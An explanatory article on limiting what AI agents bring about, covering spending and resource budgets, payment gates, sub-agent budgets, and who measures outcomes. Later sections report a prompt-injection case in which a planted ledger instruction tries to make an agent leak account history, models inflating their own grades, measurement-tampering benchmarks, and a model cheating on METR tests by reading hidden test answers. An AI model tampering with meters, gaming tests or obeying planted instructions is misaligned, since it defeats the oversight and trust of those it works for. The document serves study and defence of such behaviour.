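# Limits on what AI agents bring about: measuring outcomes and the effects nobody listed

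## What is a limit on outcomes, and how does it differ from a list of permitted actions?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions such as sending emails, running code, placing orders, renting servers or editing files. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate in an environment and take actions within it. The agent's user is whoever issues the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent, since agents often pass part of a job to other agents.

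People who deploy agents restrict them in two ways. An action-level permission allows or forbids a kind of action regardless of its results, as in "the agent may order from approved suppliers" or "the agent may not delete files". An outcome-level limit bounds a variable that describes the world, such as dollars spent, machines held or systems changed, no matter which actions affect it. An example is "total spending this month stays at or below $20,000". The variable being limited is called an outcome variable.

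On a company credit card, a monthly ceiling is an outcome-level limit, and a block on every merchant except petrol stations is an action-level permission. Researchers who test AI models routinely use outcome-level limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, a page in the documentation of its testing software Inspect, recommends capping some combination of total time, messages, turns, tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) and cost, because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing. These caps don't restrict which commands the model runs.

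### One agent, one month

Suppose a firm puts an agent in charge of its purchasing and cloud operations for a month. The agent may spend up to $20,000, rent up to 50 machines at a time, and change 12 named computer systems. It must stop on a set date.

Let x stand for the state of the world at some moment, including the record of what the agent has done so far. For each listed variable i, a function g_i picks one number out of that state, and L_i is the highest value the firm accepts. Together the limits define a set of allowed states:

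S = {x : g_i(x) ≤ L_i for every listed variable i}

| Limit in words | g_i(x) | L_i |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $20,000 | dollars spent since the month began | 20,000 |
| Hold at most 50 machines | machines held at this moment | 50 |
| Change only the 12 named systems | number of changed systems that are not among the 12 | 0 |
| Stop on the set date | number of actions taken after that date | 0 |

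The agent keeps to its limits if the state stays inside S at every moment of the month. A check on the last day alone would pass an agent that held 80 machines in the second week and 40 at the end. Spending is easier to check because the total only rises, so a breach in week two is still visible in week four. The firm must still decide whether refunds reduce the total. If they do, the agent could spend $30,000, get a third of it refunded, and pass a check on the last day.

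The permission has a simpler form. Let A be the set of allowed actions; every action the agent takes must belong to A. A checker can apply this rule to one action at a time, without totals or history. This is an advantage because the checker can refuse an action before the agent takes it.

The same simplicity means that a list of permitted actions can fail to keep spending within the budget. Suppose the firm permits any office or software purchase under $100, and the agent makes 400 purchases at $60 each, for a total of $24,000. Each purchase is in A. The 334th takes the total over the budget, to $20,040, but it is exactly like the 333 before it, so no rule about what kind of purchase is acceptable can single it out. The firm could add a rule that allows at most 333 purchases of up to $60 each, but a count of purchases is already an outcome variable.

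Delegation makes the problem worse. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, lets developers set a named spending budget that is shared by all agents that refer to that name. According to its documentation, separate allowances would let a run spend the maximum N times over by handing its work to N sub-agents. In the invented firm, ten sub-agents with $20,000 each could spend $200,000 without any of them breaking a rule. The outcome variable therefore has to be the total for the whole job, however many agents share it.

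One can also write the budget as a condition on actions: allow a purchase only if the total so far plus the price is no more than $20,000. Software often enforces budgets this way. The rule is still an outcome-level limit because it refers to total spending, regardless of when someone checks it. Someone has to measure that total, and the same purchase may be allowed early in the month but refused later. A budget can be written this way only when the effect of each action on the total is known beforehand. The price of a $60 chair is known before purchase, but the cost of a rented machine billed by use isn't known until the work is done.

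Outcome-level limits also have a gap, because they cover only the outcomes they name. Suppose one of the 12 named systems stores customer records, and a supplier's software cannot read the product list kept in the same place. The agent fixes this by opening the store to the public internet. The change costs nothing, uses no extra machine, touches a system on the list, and happens well before the stop date. None of the four numbers in the table changes, so the state is still inside S, but the firm's customer data is now public. This is an unlisted effect, meaning a consequence of the agent's behaviour that changes no outcome variable named in the limit. A permission could have prevented it if someone had thought to forbid changes to access settings.

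So each kind of rule depends on a list somebody wrote in advance, either of actions or of variables. The main reason to use both kinds is that their lists fail in different cases.

### Why leave the method open?

An outcome-level limit is attractive because its author does not have to foresee how the agent will work. The firm's manager knows how much $20,000 matters to the firm, but she probably does not know the several hundred kinds of operation that a cloud provider offers, and she has no good way to sort them into safe and unsafe before the month begins. If she permits only the operations she knows, she loses any savings the agent could have found for itself, such as moving overnight jobs to cheaper machines or merging two software licences into one.

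Asking for approval at every step does not solve this, partly because approval given by reflex protects very little. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave, notes that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that too many requests over trivial actions could lead users to confirm them all automatically (OpenAI, 2025, October 27 edition).

OpenAI has also argued more generally that written rules cannot cover every case. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which needs interpretation and rulings to supplement it. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, it wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment for situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. OpenAI is arguing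 for judgment here, not budgets, but the case for limits on outcomes rests on the same premise. People who write instructions cannot foresee everything, and a budget applies even to a method that nobody imagined.

Leaving the method open has a drawback, though. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new edition in which a user tells the model to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee waived. Customer service replies that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. Judged by spending alone, the lie is the better result because it saves $150, but a prohibition on lying, which is a kind of action, rules it out.

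### The Model Spec's "scope of autonomy"

The Model Spec puts limits on outcomes and lists of permitted actions into one agreement between the user and the agent. OpenAI added this part on September 12, 2025, in connection with the release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can take actions in the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the agent to a consultant working under a scope of work, limited to the actions, sub-goals and costs the client has agreed to.

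The October 2025 edition gives the details. A scope of autonomy settles which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (time or money spent, for instance, or data and access required), and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI wants a semi-structured record of each scope, so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit it, and suggests five fields:

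- `allowed_tools` and `tool_constraints`, which hold action-level permissions
- `max_cost` and `latest_time`, which hold outcome-level limits
- `additional_details`, which holds free text

The invented firm could enter its budget and stop date directly. Its limits of 50 machines and 12 systems have no dedicated fields, so it would have to put them under the tool constraints or in the free text, where they would presumably be harder for a program to check.

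Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. The agent may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. Any sub-agents work under the same scope and must respect later changes to it, including requests to stop. The agent must ask for a wider scope rather than exceed the current one, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest.

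OpenAI illustrates this with a business trip to London. The user asks the agent to book flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. Before booking anything, the agent proposes to spend at most $4,000 in total, complete all reservations within 24 hours, and make every booking through the user's saved travel account. The budget and deadline are limits on outcomes, while the account requirement defines which actions are permitted. According to Clubic, the October 2026 edition keeps the $4,000 and 24-hour limits, which the model must never exceed.

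The new edition also contains a case in which staying under the figure is not enough. A user has authorised the agent to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. Clubic reports that the agent must still stop in some circumstances involving the bank details, presumably because a $4,900 payment to the wrong account would be below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the old and new texts, also found a new note that the model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

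### The rule on side effects

The Model Spec has a separate rule for consequences that the scope does not mention. Under the 2025 edition, the agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep each action proportionate to the objective. It should also avoid "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm that the user may not have intended to allow. OpenAI's examples of side effects are buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files, modifying external documents, sending sensitive data to a website, expanding permissions and delegating to a sub-agent. A side effect usually means a change the agent causes that its task did not call for, but OpenAI uses the term more widely, since its examples include buying a ticket, which is what the London traveller asked for.

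Under this rule, an agent asked to unsubscribe a user from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email should first show the user the list of newsletters and offer to archive the messages instead of deleting them. It may make a backup or do a dry run before an irreversible step. It should prefer methods it can reverse itself to those the user would have to undo.

This rule does cover the open customer database. An agent that followed it would see that it was about to expand access to sensitive data for a minor fix, and would look for a narrower fix or ask. But the rule doesn't give a program a number to compare with a limit, as total spending can, so the firm relies on the agent's judgment to prevent unlisted effects. OpenAI calls the guidance a decision rubric, meaning a set of considerations for the model to balance against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly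 and effectively.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and neither users nor developers can override those at "root" level. The October 2026 edition moved the side-effects rule from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also mentions clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs in the same change. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, though he reports an assessment by Opus, an AI model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That is probably right for most jobs, since the 2025 text already let the user agree to particular side effects in the scope. It is less clear when a hurried manager tells the agent to ignore side effects and just get the work done, because such a blanket waiver could not have cancelled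 the rule at root level but apparently can at user level.

One part that stays at root level tells the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the sentence covers only side effects, and would extend it to all effects of an action. The new edition also covers consequences more generally. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which leaves out any the agent could not have predicted.

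All of this describes what OpenAI is aiming for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, current models do not yet fully reflect the updated text. A spending limit written into a scope restrains an agent only if the model has learned to respect it or other software blocks payments above it.

### Where the difficulties lie

Even a limit that a program enforces strictly can fail to protect the firm, because the program compares L_i with a reading rather than with the world itself. Whatever produces that reading is the meter. For the invented firm, the meter might be a billing page or a table of running machines. The agent that runs the firm's cloud operations may well be able to alter both, and could then lower the reading without lowering the spending.

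Unlisted effects are a problem even when the firm measures every listed variable perfectly, as the customer database shows. The firm can add variables to its list after each accident, but the list may never be long enough, and the gaps may not stay harmless as agents grow more capable.

The last difficulty is the lag between an action and the measurement of its effect. If the cloud provider reports charges a day late, the agent can pass its $20,000 limit on Tuesday and keep spending until Wednesday. If the agent signs a cheap contract with a supplier who fails to deliver the following spring, every measurement will have been within its limit when the agent stopped.

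## How are limits on spending, resources and access enforced on agents now?

Spending is the easiest outcome to limit, because software can check the price of a purchase before any money moves and block one that would break the budget. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that does this, called AgentCore payments. AWS announced its general release on August 18, 2026, in *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Agents use the service to buy data, web content and the use of other programs without a person approving each purchase. These purchases often cost less than $1 or fractions of a cent, according to the overview in AWS's documentation, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*.

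### A payment cap, step by step

The developer first opens a payment session, which limits how long the agent can make payments and, usually, how much it can spend. According to AWS's reference page *CreatePaymentSession*, the developer must set an expiry time between 15 and 480 minutes, but the spending limit is optional. Without that limit, the session still expires but doesn't cap spending.

A payment then goes as follows:

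1. The agent asks a merchant's server for something, and the server answers with a price and the web's standard code for "Payment Required".
2. The agent passes this answer to AgentCore, along with identifiers for the session and for the user's wallet.
3. AgentCore reserves the amount by subtracting it from what remains of the session's budget. If too little remains, it refuses.
4. AgentCore has the wallet provider (Coinbase, or Stripe's Privy) sign the payment.
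5. If the signing succeeds, AgentCore commits the deduction and returns a cryptographic proof of payment. If it fails, AgentCore releases the reserved amount back into the budget.
6. The agent repeats its request with the proof attached and receives what it bought.

*Technical deep dive* (2026), an article by AWS engineers reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, explains why the reservation matters when several payments run at once. An agent booking a trip may pay for the flight, hotel and car in parallel from one budget. Suppose $10 remains and two agents each want a $6 report. If both read the balance before either has paid, both go ahead and they spend $12. AgentCore reads and subtracts in one indivisible operation, so the first request leaves $4 and the second fails. In the article's own example, a research agent with a $10 session buys financial data for $0.50, a supply-chain report for $1.20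 and a benchmark dataset for $0.80, which leaves $7.50.

This check runs outside the AI model. AWS staff argue in a companion article, HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, that a hostile web page therefore can't lift the cap by tricking the agent into trying to spend more. AWS also bars the role that configures sessions from making payments, so no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. AWS's *Process a payment* documents a tool that lets the agent read its remaining budget.

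The August release, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, added an "upto" scheme, in which the agent agrees to a ceiling and the merchant charges for actual use once the job is done. This makes a strict cap harder to enforce, because a gate has to reserve the whole ceiling and release the unused part after the merchant charges. An agent with a $10 session limit and three open calls at up to $3 each would have only $1 left to spend, even if each call ended up costing 20 cents.

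### Spending that never reaches the gate

AgentCore limits only the payments that go through it. AWS's *ProcessPayment* accepts two payment types, x402 and the Machine Payment Protocol, both standards for payments between programs. Charges to the company card, cloud bills and suppliers' invoices don't count towards the session's budget, and neither do payments through rival systems for agents, such as those from Google and Visa that TechInformed describes. In the invented firm from the previous section, most of the $20,000 would probably go on machines and software licences, so AgentCore could fully enforce a $100 cap while the month's total spending far exceeded its limit.

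The cap also applies only per session. AWS's *SessionLimits* has a single field, the maximum for that session, and no session lasts longer than eight hours, so covering a 30-day month would take 90 sessions back to back. A limit of $222 on each would keep the total to $19,980, but only if nobody opens two sessions at once, so someone still has to track the monthly total. The wallet's balance also limits spending. The user fills the wallet in advance, through a page that the agent cannot reach, so if it holds $500, the agent can spend at most $500 from it, however many sessions the developer opens.

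A ceiling on each transaction doesn't bound the total, as the invented firm's 400 purchases of $60 showed. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, argues for putting strict, predictable controls outside the agent. His sample policy lets a customer-service agent issue any number of refunds, as long as each is below $500. He also mentions a rule that allows only one refund per order, for no more than the customer paid, which keeps total refunds from exceeding total sales.

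### Agent Contracts: a budget over several resources

Money is only one of the things an agent uses up. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a standard form for limiting all of them together. A contract C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ) has seven parts:

- I, the inputs the agent receives
- O, the output it must deliver, with a minimum quality
- S, the skills and tools it may use
- R, the budget for each resource
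- T, the start time and maximum duration
- Φ, the conditions that count as success
- Ψ, the conditions that end the contract whether or not it succeeded

S is an action-level permission, and R and T are outcome-level limits. The sample budget in R allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside programs, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external cost. The agent must keep c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource i, where c_i(t) is the amount used by time t and b_i is the budget for that resource. Running out of any one resource ends the contract, so an agent with no rounds left has to stop even if it has $4 left.

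The effect of a limit depends on what counts as use. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks an agent's remaining tool calls and tokens, subtracting what each step uses, but it counts a tool call only if the call succeeds. An agent that kept retrying a broken tool would never use up its allowance of calls, so its token budget would have to stop it.

### Splitting a budget among sub-agents

Ye and Tan let an agent write contracts for sub-agents, on condition that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than its own:

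R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k ≤ R_parent

The rule applies separately to each resource and at every level. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10% in reserve and gives three sub-agents 30,000 each. A sub-agent that delegates to two helpers can give them at most 30,000 in total. If another sub-agent finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 return to the shared pool, which then holds 22,000. Ye and Tan suggest a reserve of 10–15% for coordination and surprises.

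Giving each sub-agent a fixed share of the budget solves the same problem as Docker's shared budget, under which all sub-agents draw on one named allowance. With a shared allowance, no money is reserved for a sub-agent that doesn't need it, but one sub-agent can spend so much that nothing is left for the others. Fixed shares prevent that, but they require guessing in advance how much each sub-agent will need.

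The total budget is guaranteed only if each agent stays within its share, and a monitor can't always ensure that. A call's token use isn't known until the model has finished answering. A monitor that checks between calls can refuse the next call but cannot stop the current one. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, an agent that has used 49,000 may start a call that takes 20,000 and end at 69,000. In general, if one call can use up to m tokens, the total can exceed the budget by almost m. A developer can prevent this by capping the length of each answer and starting a call only if the most it could use fits within the remaining budget. This is AgentCore's reservation step, with a token ceiling in place of a price. Ye and Tan rate limits on rounds, outside calls and duration as fully enforceable, and a cost ceiling as only approximately enforceable.

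Firms also tell the agent how much budget remains, so it can economise before the monitor steps in. This helps, but agents judge their own budgets badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier agents estimate at each step the minimum and maximum budget they would still need, and raise an alarm if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they would probably fail. Skill at the tasks only weakly predicted skill at budgeting (a correlation of about 0.35), so a firm can't assume that a more capable model will budget better. Training did improve budgeting.

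### What the contracts achieved in experiments

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small Google models from 2025. In the largest, one agent wrote Python code, and another tested it and asked for revisions. The pair attempted 70 programming problems under a contract that limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, with regular updates on what was left. They also attempted the same problems without a contract, with no token limit, up to six rounds, and no information about resources.

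| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 50,000-token ceiling can't directly explain much of the 90% saving, because the average run under contract used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The cap on rounds and the budget updates probably account for most of it, but the design doesn't separate their effects. The variance in token use fell by a factor of about 525. Without a contract, the standard deviation was roughly 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few enormous runs of the kind a budget is meant to stop must account for much of the total. The pair also solved fewer problems under contract, 37 instead of 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

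The test of delegation used a chain of three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The sub-agents' budgets never added up to more than the parent's, which is unsurprising because the software checks the sum when it hands the budgets out. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000, or 40% too many, by the time the monitor halted it. The whole chain had 100,000 tokens, so a reserve of 10–15% would not quite have covered the extra 16,000. The chain would have stayed within its total only if the other agents had used less than their shares.

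Tighter limits also made agents fail more often. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, and agents with 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning solved 86%. In the 30-second group, 26% of runs timed out, which would account for most of the failures. In the remaining experiment, agents wrote crisis announcements for 24 scenarios. Contracts cut token use by 23% with no measurable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

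Together, these results support using a budget to protect against the rare disastrous run. They provide little evidence on whether a budget improves an ordinary run, and none on agents that try to get around it.

### Limits on what a task has touched

A count of dollars or tokens doesn't capture which systems an agent has been into. Matt Silverlock works at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic for other organisations. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes to limit a task by its own history: whatever the task has already touched can only shrink what it may do next. If A_t is the set of actions open to the task at step t, then

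A_(t+1) ⊆ A_t

Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet. The starting set A_0 contains only what the job's template lists and what the person behind the job may do anyway. The software blocks everything else. A policy written in advance specifies which events shrink the set and which actions each event removes.

His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two of a company's ledgers every night. For ten minutes, it may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a short summary to the finance team's channel. When the agent fetches the report, the software around it identifies the report as protected data and withholds it from the model. The software then shuts off both routes to the processor and waits for every control point to confirm the change before giving the model the report.

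One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the software blocks it. The agent was allowed to open support cases when the task began, but no longer is. A separate network filter would also block a direct connection. The data can't leave through the summary either, because the summary has a fixed format of statuses and totals, with a size limit and no free text.

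An ordinary list of permitted actions would have allowed the support case, since the job sometimes needs one, and a spending limit would have been irrelevant. The ratchet works because it treats the set of things touched during the task as an outcome to track, and uses it to determine which actions are still allowed. The restriction covers all work belonging to the task, so the agent can't escape it by handing the job to a sub-agent. A person can't lift it midway either, and has to authorise a new task instead.

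This strictness will sometimes block legitimate work. If the report reveals a real error that only the processor can fix, the agent can no longer open the support case. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will deny harmless activity, and wants those refusals to inform the next version of the template. The remaining weaknesses he names are an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, an output format that allows too much, and any path that bypasses the controls. He doubts that anyone can build a complete solution today for an agent that serves several people with different rights. The model is a design, and Silverlock gives no test results.

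### Hard caps, average limits and penalties

People who train agents also build budgets into the training, where "the agent must stay within $20,000" can mean three different things. Let C be the amount the agent spends in a month.

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hard cap | C ≤ 20,000 in every month |
| Expected-cost constraint | E[C] ≤ 20,000, where E[C] is the average over all the months that could occur |
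| Penalty | maximise E[R − λ · max(0, C − 20,000)], where R is the reward and λ the charge per dollar overspent |

A hard cap allows no exceptions. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits this strict, which must hold with probability 1 even while the agent is learning. AgentCore's check is a hard cap on the payments it signs. The cap limits the loss but doesn't ensure the money buys anything. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, each tool has a fixed price but returns uncertain results, so an agent can spend its whole budget and still lack an answer.

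The expected-cost constraint comes from constrained Markov decision processes, a model that *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) credits to Altman (1999). At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and a cost, and moves to a new state with some probability. In the version that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, a way of behaving is acceptable if its average total cost is at or below a threshold.

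A limit on average spending still allows a single run to go far over budget. Suppose the budget is $20,000 a month, and the agent spends $15,000 in nine months out of ten and $60,000 in the tenth. The average is (9 × 15,000 + 60,000) / 10 = $19,500, so the agent satisfies the constraint despite spending three times its budget in one month. A large company may be able to absorb that, but a firm with $30,000 in the bank would be insolvent.

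The two forms are equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so if the average is zero, practically every run has a cost of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a constraint as hard when its threshold equals the lowest cost any run can have. For the invented firm, "change no system outside the 12" means the same in either form, but "spend at most $20,000" does not.

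An agent that is penalized for overspending can still choose to overspend. Suppose the penalty rate λ is 2 points per dollar over budget, and overspending by $40,000 earns an extra 100,000 points of reward. The penalty is 80,000 points, so the agent overspends and comes out 20,000 points ahead. At λ = 3, the penalty is 120,000 points and the agent stays within budget, but it would still overspend by that amount if the extra reward were 130,000 points. A penalty works like a cap only if it is larger than any possible gain from overspending, and the person setting it rarely knows how large those gains can get.

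Training methods often try to keep expected cost within a limit by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward and adjusting λ as the agent learns. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies finding and adjusting λ as the main difficulty. Even when this succeeds, the agent only tends to stay within budget. That is useful but weaker than a check that refuses the payment, so a firm that needs a hard cap has to put one outside the model.

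### What can be counted, and what can be blocked

How well any of these methods can work depends on the variable being limited. A cloud provider can refuse to start the 51st machine because the agent has to ask the provider for it, but it can't stop the agent from renting a machine elsewhere. Silverlock would issue credentials (the keys and passwords that open other systems) for one task at a time and have them expire when the task ends. This makes them easy to count, but the count would miss a password that the agent finds in an old file.

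Debts are the hardest to limit. An agent that orders $30,000 of equipment on 60-day terms spends nothing this month, so no transaction passes through a payment gate. If it agrees to a recurring charge, a spending limit on an eight-hour session counts only the instalments due in those eight hours. The firm may not learn of the debt until the supplier sends an invoice.

| Variable | Can it be counted? | Who can count it? | Can it be blocked in advance? |
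|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Yes, separately for each way of paying | The payment service, bank or card issuer; the firm has to add up the total | Yes, if the payment passes a gate and has a fixed price or ceiling |
| Computing power | Yes, as machines, running time or tokens | The cloud or model provider; software that monitors the agent | Yes for machines, calls and running time; approximately for tokens and charges based on use |
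| Data volume | Partly, as bytes or records on monitored routes | The database, the software that runs the agent's tools, the network filter | Yes on monitored routes, through size limits and fixed formats |
| Credentials | Yes for those issued for the task; no for those the agent finds or creates elsewhere | The service that issues them | Yes for new ones; no for passwords left where the agent can read them |
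| Systems changed | Yes for direct changes through monitored tools; poorly for knock-on changes | The software that runs the tools, and each system's owner | Yes for direct changes, by refusing every system not on the list; no for changes that one system passes on to another |
| Debts incurred | Late and incompletely | The supplier or lender; the firm's accountants once they see the contract or invoice | Only by forbidding the agent to sign contracts or order on credit, which is an action-level permission |

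## Who measures the outcome, and can the agent change the measurement?

A limit is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on, so it matters who does the measuring, how much they know, and whether they would benefit from a wrong result.

### Four possible owners of the meter

In the invented firm, the agent could add up its own purchases. The operator (the firm or team that runs the agent) could take the total from the firm's books. A counterparty such as the bank or the cloud provider could report what it has charged. Or the firm could hire an independent auditor to calculate the total.

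| Owner | What it has access to | What it gains from a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Everything it has ordered, by every route | A low total lets it keep working and makes the job look like a success |
| The operator | The company's accounts, contracts and logs | Nothing if the money is its own; room to take more risk if somebody else set the limit |
| The counterparty | Its own dealings with the agent | A high total brings in more revenue; a low one costs it money |
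| The independent auditor | Whatever it measures itself or receives from the others | Repeat business, if the party under audit chooses and pays it; less work, if nobody checks its figures |

The agent is the best informed of the four and has the most to gain from a low figure. A cloud provider loses revenue on any machine it forgets to bill, so a firm worried about undercounting can rely more on the provider's bill. But that bill leaves out machines rented elsewhere, just as AgentCore's total leaves out payments made by other routes.

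### An agent that grades itself

Measurement tampering means changing a meter's reading without bringing about the outcome the reading should show. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) works out when an agent gains by tampering. ("Wireheading" is an older name for an agent manipulating the measurement of its own reward.) Tampering affects the reading directly, while an honest action affects it only through its effect on the world.

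Suppose each reading gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1. Tampering is always possible and always earns 1, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. The agent values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now, where γ is at least 0 and below 1. Tampering at every step is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that tampers at every step gets a total reward of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that works honestly for one step, earning r, and then does the best it can gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is above zero. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the two totals are 10 and 9.8. An agent that cares only about the reading will therefore tamper every time, even if it is good at the job. The proof assumes that tampering always works, so it no longer applies once somebody checks readings and withholds the reward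 for false ones.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to see whether they would learn to do this. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In one version of the training, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside score. In a third, the model did not grade itself.

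When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came only from outside scoring, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades, but its accuracy on arithmetic still reached 0.75, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

Rewarding the model based on the outside score reduced the inflation but did not make its grades accurate. Self-grades for summaries still exceeded true accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. In arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the excess was close to zero or negative. An agent's report on its own work can therefore be badly wrong even when the agent gains nothing from the error, especially if success is a matter of judgment. Africa and Ting tested only small models and a very simple form of tampering, and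 they caution that larger models might refrain from tampering or do it more subtly.

### Detecting tampering: the 2023 benchmarks

If someone other than the agent measures the outcome, they need a way to tell true measurements from false ones. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets to test methods for this. Each example includes several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred.

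The trusted set represents simple cases, where people understand what the AI did, and every measurement in it matches the truth. The untrusted set contains harder cases, including "fake positives", in which every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector has to separate these from real positives, and its training cannot use the truth about any untrusted example.

| Dataset | Outcome in question | Measurements | Training examples | How well detection worked |
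|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program runs? | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transactions | 3,825 | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
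| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Three features of the edited text | 5,313 | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

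One of the more successful techniques for detecting tampering relies on disagreement between measurements. If the bank's website shows that the AI reached its profit target but the bank denies it over the phone, someone may have forged the website. Roger and colleagues trained a detector to pick out such cases from the internal representations of a language model. They hoped it would also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree. The technique requires several measurements, so a firm that relies on one billing page can't use it.

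The paper contradicts itself about the diamonds and the stories. According to its discussion, some techniques almost matched a detector trained on the truth, but according to its results section, none came close. The larger limitation is that Roger and colleagues created the mismatches between measurements and truth themselves. No AI was trying to get past the detectors, and they acknowledge that their techniques might do worse if one were.

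### Strong models and the score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered real cases of this in June 2026 when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can run without stopping. The test used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

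METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

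| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

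METR's result shows that a strong model sometimes tries to raise its score instead of doing the task, but it doesn't give a rate that would apply to purchasing or cloud work. METR believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It also counted only the cheating it detected, so any undetected cases would make even the 11.3-hour figure too high.

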